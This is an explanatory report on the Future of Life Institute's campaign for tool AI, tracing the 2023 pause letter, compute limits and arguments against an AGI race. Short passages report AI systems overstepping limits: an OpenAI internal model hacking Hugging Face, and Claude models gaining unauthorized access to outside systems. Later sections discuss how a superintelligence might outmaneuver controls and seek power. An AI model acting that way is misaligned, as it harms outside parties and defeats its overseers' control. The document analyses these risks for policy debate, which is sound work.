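# The Future of Life Institute's campaign for tool AI over superintelligence

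## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what is tool AI?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. It became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. It now campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, and for companies to build "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that serves human purposes and stays under human control.

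### The organization

Five people founded the institute in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist. The institute held its launch event at MIT that May, according to its *Our history* page. At first, volunteers did the work and Krakovna coordinated them.

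All five founders still sit on the board. Aguirre is president and chief executive. Tegmark, who was still president in late 2024, is now chair. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists 38 staff, including Aguirre, and 20 of them work on policy. The staff include a liaison to US faith groups and an organizer for outreach to labor unions, which are unusual jobs for a group that began among physicists and AI researchers. The institute has offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington, and its policy team and board decide its positions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page.

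Before 2023 the institute mostly held conferences, gave research grants and published open letters. In January 2015 it brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in Puerto Rico. That meeting led to an open letter on research to make AI beneficial, and the institute started a grant program for AI safety the same year. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI development that the state of California endorsed in 2018. The institute also campaigned against autonomous weapons. Its short film *Slaughterbots* was shown at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva in November 2017, and more than 5,000 people and organizations have signed its 2018 pledge that no machine should decide to take a human life.

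None of this early work on AI demanded that companies stop making their systems more capable. Some of that attitude remains on the staff page, where a passage about the institute's community of safety researchers describes the way to a safer future as "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. This fits poorly with the institute's campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

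### Compute, agents, AGI and superintelligence

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts until the system performs well. "Compute" is the computation used to train or run such a system. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) estimates that training models such as OpenAI's GPT series takes about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds without rest, would need around a billion years to do as much.

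Running a model takes compute too. Aguirre roughly estimates that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is enough for a language model to handle text at human speed. Models that reason at length before answering need far more. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 needs around 10²⁰ FLOP/s to work on visual puzzles at the pace of a competent person. By contrast, he says AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A system can therefore be superhuman at one task with very little compute, which matters to the institute because its policy program would limit compute.

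An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing websites, running code or steering a vehicle. It chooses each step based on the last, without waiting for a person to approve it. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but adding software around the same model can turn it into one.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary considerably. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard he points out no single human meets. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Aguirre compares dealing with it to negotiating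 with a more advanced civilization.

### The three-property test

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor threshold because people's abilities differ enormously, and an AI system may be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at original thinking. So he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and asks how much of each property a system has. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, a Future of Life Institute policy paper from February 2025, contains the same test.

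Autonomy is independence of action. A strongly autonomous system can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Generality is breadth of ability. A strongly general system can handle a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence here means competence. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks to qualify.

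The institute then counts how many of the three a system has to a high degree. The table shows the count for some familiar kinds of AI.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Only if it drives as well as a skilled person | 1 or 2 |
| Early chatbot (GPT-3) | No | Yes | No | 1 |
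| Chatbot with expert-level reasoning (o3) | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| General software agent | Yes | Yes | Only if it matches experts across many tasks | 2 or 3 |

AlphaFold is better than any human at its task, but it can do nothing else and takes no actions. GPT-3 could attempt almost any text task but did many of them badly. Both texts give autonomous vehicles as an example of strong autonomy but not of strong generality, and neither settles whether they count as intelligent. By the definition above, a car that drives as well as a skilled driver would count. Aguirre adds that driving reliably enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though the task looks narrow and fairly small systems can do it passably.

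The boundary of AGI falls within the last row. Suppose a company gives a software agent a job in the morning. The agent plans the work, writes and tests the code, looks up what it needs, fixes its own mistakes and delivers the result in the evening. It is autonomous, and if it can work on contracts or market research the next day, it is also general. While its work falls short of an expert's, it has only these two of the three properties. Once it matches experts across a broad range of such jobs, it has all three, and the institute classes it as AGI. The agent only has to get better at its work to cross that boundary, and doesn't have to be conscious or a new kind of machine.

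This is a lower bar than Aguirre's "full" AGI, which requires top-expert performance in nearly every field. In March 2025, he knew of no example of full AGI. He thought o3 with added tools might "possibly" have reached the grade below, expert-level work with limited autonomy, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

Aguirre defines tool AI as AI that is not strong in all three properties and that people can control to a degree that fits its capability. Systems strong in only one property worry him least. Those strong in two are more useful and riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort. He claims only that tools are not inherently unsafe, not that they are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

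The Future of Life Institute's paper defines tool AI differently, as AI that people can control "with an assurance level commensurate with its Risk Tier". The tier rises with the number of strong properties a system has. This definition does not exclude AGI. A system with all three properties would qualify if its makers could prove mathematically that it was controllable, as the paper would require. The difference between the two texts had little practical effect when they appeared because, by Aguirre's account, such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties. If proof methods improve enough, the institute will have to decide whether a provably controllable AGI is a tool.

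### How firm is the line?

The test's obvious weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates a 90% likelihood that known techniques will bring AI's capacity for goal-directed action to human level and beyond.

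The row for o3 shows why the definition of autonomy matters. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks unsupervised "or can easily be made to", a phrase the institute's paper lacks. Under the paper's wording, an expert-level chatbot has only two of the three properties until someone adds software that lets it act, while under Aguirre's it may have all three from the start. His wording is harder to apply, since a regulator would have to judge what others could do with a model, but it is also harder to evade. As technical remedies, he mentions training models to be deliberately weak at planning and building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

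### Where the term comes from

People were arguing about whether a tool would stay a tool well before the institute existed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the contrast between tools and agents prominent in 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. He objected that the group had neglected the difference. His example, which a discussion post titled *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it has no goal of its own that it tries to maximize. It displays a route and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would act on its own answer.

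Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, discussed the dangers of AGI with Karnofsky in 2011, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, traces the notion of a "tool mode" to a follow-up discussion that July. The essay argues that tool AIs tend to become agents. It also warns that answers from a system without any power to act might still manipulate the people who read them, and that people can misuse even a safe tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, treating the proposal as a kind of planning oracle that does not modify itself.

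Karnofsky distinguished systems that show their results to a person from systems that act on those results themselves. The institute looks at how many properties a system combines. A self-driving car is plainly an agent in Karnofsky's sense, but the institute can accept it as tool AI because it is narrow. Karnofsky's purpose was to suggest a way to design advanced AI that might avoid the danger, whereas the institute wants a category that legislators can use.

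The institute adopted the term gradually. In a statement for a US Senate forum on AI in October 2023, published by Schumer's Senate office, Tegmark divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable ones, often called superintelligence. The controllable group included systems about as proficient as the brightest human minds. Under the 2025 test, such a system counts as AGI if it can also act alone, so the threshold is now lower. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reported that by November 2024 Tegmark was arguing for "tool AI" and against building AGI, at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon. The institute used the same contrast in a newsletter title, *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*.

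### Official positions and Aguirre's essays

The Future of Life Institute itself published two of the texts that define the campaign. Its formal statement, *Our Position on AI* (2024), supports a pause on the most advanced AI experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, and calls the alternative "human-empowering" AI. The other text, a February 2025 paper on safety standards, has no personal byline.

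Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human*, the fullest account of tool AI. A notice on its website states that the views are his and not the institute's official position, "though they are compatible". The institute is still closely connected to the work. It holds the copyright, and Tegmark, Tallinn and several of the staff commented on the manuscript. *Keep the Future Human* and the institute's paper contain nearly the same table of risk tiers, but they differ on AGI. The institute's paper requires formal mathematical verification, while Aguirre asks for a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. His later essay *Control Inversion* appears on the Future of Life Institute's home page as a study by him.

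*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a coalition statement that the institute endorsed alongside many other organizations, including labor unions, religious groups and AI campaigners.

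## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what followed?

In mid-March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the most powerful language model then on the market. Two weeks later the institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading lab agreed. Over the following year the institute stopped relying on voluntary restraint and began asking governments for a lasting limit.

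### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described an "out-of-control race" to build AI systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It argued that unelected tech leaders should not decide for everyone whether to build such systems. OpenAI had recently written that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit the growth of compute. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

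The pause had to be public and verifiable, and all the key companies had to take part. It would apply only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so companies could keep selling and improving the systems they had. Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

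Meanwhile, developers were to help policymakers set up a system of regulation. The institute wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of compute, watermarks to identify AI-made material, and auditing and certification. It also wanted liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political upheaval. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the launch, acknowledged that all this would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months.

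The letter's fallback, stated in one sentence, was that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The institute did not suggest which governments should act, under what legal power or for how long. Its later demands are largely an attempt to supply those details.

The letter's threshold was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whose work the letter cited, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute answered that total training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some amount, but it didn't give a number. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not have known exactly what the threshold was.

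### Who signed, and why

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on launch day. By May 5 there were 27,565, and the total later passed 30,000.

The letter leaked on social media before its release, and pranksters added a few fake signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The institute then tightened its checks. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company could have ordered a pause, but Communications of the ACM noted that they did not sign. Three DeepMind researchers did, including Krakovna,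 one of the institute's founders.

The signatories had different concerns. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wrote that AI had passed "a critical threshold" because machines could now converse with people and pass as human. Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and longtime critic of large language models, doubts that making them bigger will produce AGI. Six months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he complained that models make things up, that companies hide what data they train on, and that bad actors were starting to exploit the technology. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also feared misuse. Tallinn said he had wanted to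 publicize experts' fears and see how people responded.

Some signatories had AI businesses of their own. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, known for its image generator. His company could have continued its work under the pause if its models stayed below GPT-4's level. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, which he left in 2018, and had given the institute $10 million in 2015. In July 2023, before the proposed six months were over, he announced a new AI company, xAI.

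Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed the letter on the first day but told Murray he doubted whether anyone could implement a real pause. The institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with the letter completely. The long list of signatories is good evidence that experts were alarmed in early 2023, but weaker evidence that they thought a pause would work.

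### The objections

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote listed *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models by Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four responded with a joint statement, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Fox Business quoted it at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They also thought talk of digital minds deceives people into imagining a sentient being behind the text. In their view, the danger was that companies were already exploiting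 people, centralizing power and increasing inequality. They wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability and to end exploitative labor practices.

Tegmark defended the footnote, telling Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This defense fails because the sentence in question attributes profound risks to AI with "human-competitive intelligence", one of the phrases the four authors singled out as hype. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a similar complaint. The institute had cited her research on how AI might worsen existential risks such as nuclear war, but her point was that AI need not reach human level to do so. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another of the cited researchers, stood by the letter.

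The institute had a better answer on the larger question of priorities. It listed discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated economic power among the harms that concerned it, pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, and denied that anyone had to choose between present and future dangers. Several of the letter's proposals, including liability and audits, would apply to both, but the pause itself would not have applied to models already in use.

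AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* made this point by pairing each danger in the letter with one that already existed. The institute warned of machine-made propaganda, while the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles it drafted with an automated tool. The institute asked whether to automate all jobs, while AI companies were using artists' work without payment. The newsletter also argued that containment suits nuclear weapons but not language models, which are far cheaper to build. A model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop.

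The laptop example is a weak objection to the letter, which asked for a halt only at the frontier, where few companies could afford to train models. It does suggest that a pause can only delay the spread of a capability that somebody has already built. The newsletter also claimed that size was no longer the main source of improvement, and that new abilities and risks would come mainly from connecting models to other software. That claim has held up better, and a limit on training compute alone misses much of what such connections add.

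Others suspected that the pause would mostly help OpenAI's competitors. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that it would freeze OpenAI's position while other companies, many listed as affiliations of the signatories, improved their models. The investor Bill Ackman worried about "bad guys" catching up. The institute replied that six months was too short for them to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument holds only for a short pause, and the institute gave it up when it began asking for 15 years.

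The institute answered those who thought a pause unworkable by citing research on recombinant DNA. Scientists halted some experiments in the 1970s and resumed them under rules set at their 1975 conference at Asilomar. The institute also believed that the AI labs privately wanted a pause and that a joint public commitment would free them from competitive pressure. The DNA case is not a close parallel, because the biologists were mostly restraining their own academic research, whereas AI companies would have had to trust commercial rivals.

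Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who had earlier argued with Karnofsky over tool AI, wrote in *Time* that the letter did not go far enough and called for an indefinite halt. The institute later moved much closer to his position.

### No lab paused

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was describing OpenAI's schedule, not making the public and verifiable commitment that the letter called for. The company announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

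When the six months ran out in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute backed regulation. It wanted governments to require registration of large concentrations of computing hardware, audits of powerful systems, and licenses that developers could obtain only by proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, Tegmark called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. He also wanted the government to force companies to pause.

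In the same interview, Tegmark said the letter's "key goal" had been to "mainstream the conversation" so that people felt safe voicing their fears, and he judged that part a success. But in the week of the launch, the institute had said its "central hope" was that the racing companies would pause and coordinate. Both aims may have been sincere, and Tallinn's account fits the one Tegmark gave. But Tegmark gave it after the call for a pause had failed, and it makes the letter look more successful than it does when judged by what its text asked for.

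A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, making vast investments in new infrastructure. Governments had begun to act, but he thought the technology had moved faster. He concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

Support for some way to slow AI development later grew inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, stressed that the employees wanted the option to slow down later and were not asking for an immediate slowdown. The same newsletter mentions a podcast in which Altman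 said that OpenAI had at least partly halted to fix severe misalignment problems, after one of its internal models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On that account, OpenAI was responding to its own failure, whereas the institute had proposed a joint pause at a fixed threshold.

### From six months to at least 15 years

Aguirre had dropped the time limit well before the first anniversary. In November 2023 he posted the first version of an essay about AI that outperforms human experts across a wide range of tasks. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), a revision from September 2024, says of companies building such AI, "Not now, perhaps not ever." He proposed indefinite limits on how much compute anyone may use to train a neural network and how fast anyone may run one.

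He also sketched how to introduce the limit. The US government would first ask companies, on grounds of national security, to stop training above it. Within about a year, the government would require them to register large training runs and require chip manufacturers to build controls into their hardware. A large cluster of chips would then need regular permission from a "custodian", such as the manufacturer, to keep computing. Next, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and set up a United Nations agency. Finally, the agency and its members would agree on binding limits, which the agency could enforce by refusing permission to compute.

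This was a serious answer to the complaint that nobody could enforce a pause. An earlier text left the limits as the letters N and M, but the 2024 revision set them at 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for running a model. A top consumer graphics card of the time would need about a thousand years to do even a tenth of the computation allowed for training, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners.

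Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Aguirre's permanent limit was about five times higher than the letter's threshold.

The institute adopted its own formal position in May 2024. The table compares the three texts.

| | Future of Life Institute's letter, March 2023 | Aguirre's essay, 2023–24 | Future of Life Institute's position, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training and running neural networks above compute limits | New frontier training runs, and all development of superintelligence |
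| Where the line is | GPT-4, with no number | 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in the 2024 text | No number |
| Who acts | Labs, or governments if labs fail | US government, then a UN agency | Not specified for the pause or moratorium |
| How long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Until adequate oversight exists for frontier runs; at least 15 years for superintelligence |
| What would end it | No explicit test | The agency judges a higher limit safe, for example because of provable guarantees | For superintelligence: safety guarantees that match the risk, widespread benefit, and global deliberation and consent |

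The biggest change is in the last two rows. The letter gave the labs six months to complete a task but contained no rule for what should happen if they failed. The 2024 position starts from a lasting ban on superintelligence and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift it. Part of this idea was already in the letter, which included the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that principle had no six-month limit.

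The institute's position is stricter than Aguirre's plan in one respect. The agency in his plan could raise the limit as soon as it judged this safe. The institute wants a moratorium to last until the safety guarantees exist, and for at least 15 years even if they exist sooner. It does not explain why it chose 15 years. Its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence still sets conditions but no minimum number of years.

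### Stated reasons and outside guesses

The Future of Life Institute says it turned to governments mainly because companies under competitive pressure will not stop by themselves. In its 2024 position, the institute criticizes "responsible scaling" policies, under which a company promises to pause if its models become too dangerous, because they are voluntary and take effect only once the danger is plain. The pause that the letter asked of the labs was also voluntary, so the first criticism applies equally to it.

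The institute argues for a lasting limit partly because nobody can predict what the next generation of models will be able to do, so it regards each large training run as an experiment on the public. Aguirre adds that nobody knows which generation will escape control, and that a system is very hard to withdraw once it has spread. He would therefore rather stop too early than too late. He thinks little would be lost by waiting, because existing and narrower systems can provide most of the benefits and humanity can always build the rest later. This is the most disputable part of the argument, because someone with a disease that only much more capable AI could help cure would lose a great deal by waiting 15 years.

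Some critics suspected Musk of using the letter to slow down his competitors. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The launch of xAI made the suspicion about Musk more reasonable, but that motive doesn't explain the behavior of the institute well, since the institute's later demands would restrict xAI as much as OpenAI.

The four researchers behind *Stochastic Parrots*, in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced, called the institute a "longtermist organization", one that gives great moral weight to the distant future, and associated it with a vision of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Neither the letter nor the 2024 position appeals to such a future. In the 2024 position, the institute raises concerns about monopolies, surveillance and lost jobs, and says that "a handful of tech billionaires" should not decide the future.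 Some of this is close to what the four researchers had said regulators should worry about. The institute does not credit them, and its letter had already objected to the power of unelected tech leaders.

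## Why does the institute oppose a race to AGI?

The institute wants governments to act because it believes that competition stops companies from restraining themselves. Its case against racing goes further than the familiar complaint that companies in a hurry cut corners. Aguirre and Tegmark argue that even the winner would lose, because whoever first builds a superintelligent agent will not stay in charge of it. Their argument has five steps:

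1. Each developer fears that a rival will get there first, so each spends less time on safety than it would otherwise choose.
2. AI that can do AI research will speed up the building of better AI, so AGI will lead to superintelligence.
3. People could not control a superintelligent agent.
4. Power would therefore pass to the agent, and away from the company or country that built it.
5. Since no racer can win, all of them would do better to stop.

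There is good evidence that competition weakens safety. The claim about control is much harder to test, since nobody has built a superintelligence. The five steps also leave out an assumption about how rivals will behave, which is needed to conclude that everyone should stop.

### How competition weakens safety

Aguirre thinks companies are racing because automating human labor could win them a large share of the world economy, which produces about $100 trillion a year. Governments talk about economic and scientific leadership, but he believes they privately regard AGI as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Each racer also assumes it would be the best steward of the power it hopes to gain.

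Suppose two companies each have a new model ready, and thorough testing would take three months. If only one company tests, it loses three months of sales and three months of using the model to build the next one. That company alone bears the loss, while everyone benefits from avoiding an accident. Both companies may therefore skip testing, even if they sincerely want both to test.

People inside the companies describe their situation similarly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", as Fortune (2026) reported. He said they believe that no rival would act as responsibly as they do, and that they therefore have the best chance of building extremely powerful AI safely. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, said researchers keep building dangerous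 systems largely because of financial incentives and fear of geopolitical rivals.

The clearest example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 loosened its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the kind of voluntary promise to pause that the institute had already criticized. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a charge Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, accused Anthropic of abandoning a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she also complains that the company always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its current chatbot could do.

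Anthropic had hoped that competition could instead improve safety, with a careful company at the frontier pushing its rivals to copy its practices. This happened to some extent, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published similar policies within about eight months of Anthropic's. But stopping while rivals carry on hurts a company far more than publishing a policy does, and Anthropic gave up the part of its policy about stopping.

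Accidents are weaker evidence against a race, because a company with no rivals might make the same mistakes. The Hugging Face hack happened while OpenAI was testing a model, and Anthropic has reported that Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on haste. He argues that OpenAI removed restrictions from its agents because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test, but concedes that it may also have wanted to impress investors. One of his readers replied that companies have to run such tests, since competitors and hostile states will use these agents anyway.

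### Why the winner would lose control

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that human control of an AI system requires people to be able to understand what it is doing, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that a superintelligence would outmaneuver anyone who tried to restrain it, and that even a well-meaning one would be too fast and complex for people to supervise. He also argues that companies in a race would not build strong controls.

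Aguirre expects that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, an agent would do 800 hours of work, or about twenty working weeks, while its supervisor slept for eight hours. He compares the supervisor to a chief executive who lives in slow motion while the company runs at normal speed.

Speed alone does not prevent control, however. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor can grow faster than an operator can respond, so engineers install automatic systems to shut it down. These work because the reactor doesn't look for ways around them, and because the engineers know in advance which readings indicate danger. Speed prevents control only when an agent resists its controls, or when nobody can specify what should trigger them.

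Complexity has a similar limit. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read, though Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). Mathematicians could trust it because a computer had checked every step. People can therefore sometimes rely on work they do not understand, but only if they can state exactly what counts as success, which nobody can do for running a company or a country.

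The limits of human oversight support Aguirre's conclusion better than the argument that an agent would fight its makers, because they matter even if the agent has no desire for power. An override is useful only if the supervisor can tell when to use it. If an agent is right far more often than its supervisor, most of the supervisor's refusals will make the company worse off, and a competitor that refuses less often will overtake it. The supervisor will then have good reasons to stop refusing, even while keeping the power to do so.

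A fight between people and an AI system requires a conflict of goals. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the system would also have to choose a plan partly because it expected the plan to lead to a takeover, and that this choice would be rational only if the plan had a realistic chance of success. Aguirre thinks developers cannot rule this out. He argues that training can make a system behave as if it cares what people want, but that making it really care is a far deeper problem.

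Some critics doubt that an AGI would subjugate people even if its goals conflicted with theirs. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents usually settle into some form of coexistence, so an AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. But this pattern applies to agents powerful enough to matter to each other, and people might not be powerful enough to matter to a superintelligence. An AGI that avoided people would also be of little use to the company that had spent billions of dollars building it.

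Another objection is that power is not a fixed quantity. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* treats power as anything, such as money or technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. AI systems could gain a lot of both while people also became richer, so Bales separates the question of whether people would lose power from whether AI would gain it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that superintelligence would disempower humanity, but it weakens the claim that no racer would win less. A company that hopes to dominate the world through its AI fails if the AI makes the important decisions, even if everyone is richer.

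Mowshowitz supports Aguirre on this point. In *AI #197* (2026), he reports that many people now say they oppose handing the future over to AI, but he argues that the pressure to do so would be very strong once a superintelligence existed. He thinks all the known alternatives look even worse. If nobody can find a good plan for a superintelligence that shares human values, he argues, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion based on the value of autonomy, and would count even obedient superintelligent agents as a kind of existential catastrophe.

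The weakest step in Aguirre's argument is the one from AGI to superintelligence. An AGI that only matches human experts would be much easier to contain than a system that outclasses everyone, and a country that had a million of them and stopped there could gain an enormous advantage. Aguirre answers that competition would keep the country from stopping, because a rival could use its own AGI to build something better. He may well be right, but then *Control Inversion* shows that AGI is a bad point at which to try to stop a race, and leaves open whether AGI itself can be controlled.

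Some people at the companies racing to build AGI take the essay seriously. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described it in his newsletter, Import AI, as gesturing at "some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

### Should democracies get there first?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an influential case for racing in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He feared that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI for repression and conquest, and saw no reason to think the technology would favor democracy on its own. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly, secure its supply of chips and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even its adversaries would eventually prefer accepting this bargain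 to competing.

Tegmark replied within days in *The Hopium Wars*, published on the forum LessWrong, and called the plan a "suicide race". He argued that both sides lose a race to uncontrollable AI as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thought developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the entente relied on the hope that somebody would solve control in time. He wanted the United States and China to each impose safety standards on their own companies and compete at building tool AI instead.

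A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Give each possible outcome a value to one of the two countries:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It builds superintelligence first and keeps control | W |
| Its rival builds superintelligence first and keeps control | −D |
| Either one builds superintelligence and loses control | −L |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the builder keeps control. Building first is worth *q*W − (1 − *q*)L to the country, and letting its rival build first is worth −*q*D − (1 − *q*)L. The difference is *q*(W + D), which is positive whenever *q* is above zero. A country that is certain somebody will build superintelligence therefore has a reason to be first, even if its chance of keeping control is low.

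The result changes if it is possible that nobody builds superintelligence. Building it first is then better than nobody building it only if *q*, the chance of keeping control, is greater than L/(W + L), where W is how good winning would be and L is how bad losing control would be. If losing control would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good, *q* has to be above 99%.

Tegmark thinks *q*, the chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, is close to zero and that the countries can agree to stop. Amodei's plan makes sense if *q* is reasonably high, or if somebody will build superintelligence anyway. In the model, a low *q* makes the race hardly worth winning, but a country that stops alone may still gain nothing, because its rival may go on to build a superintelligence and lose control of it, harming everyone. The institute's argument leaves this out. Stopping helps if the rival stops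 too, or if the delay gives researchers time to make control more likely.

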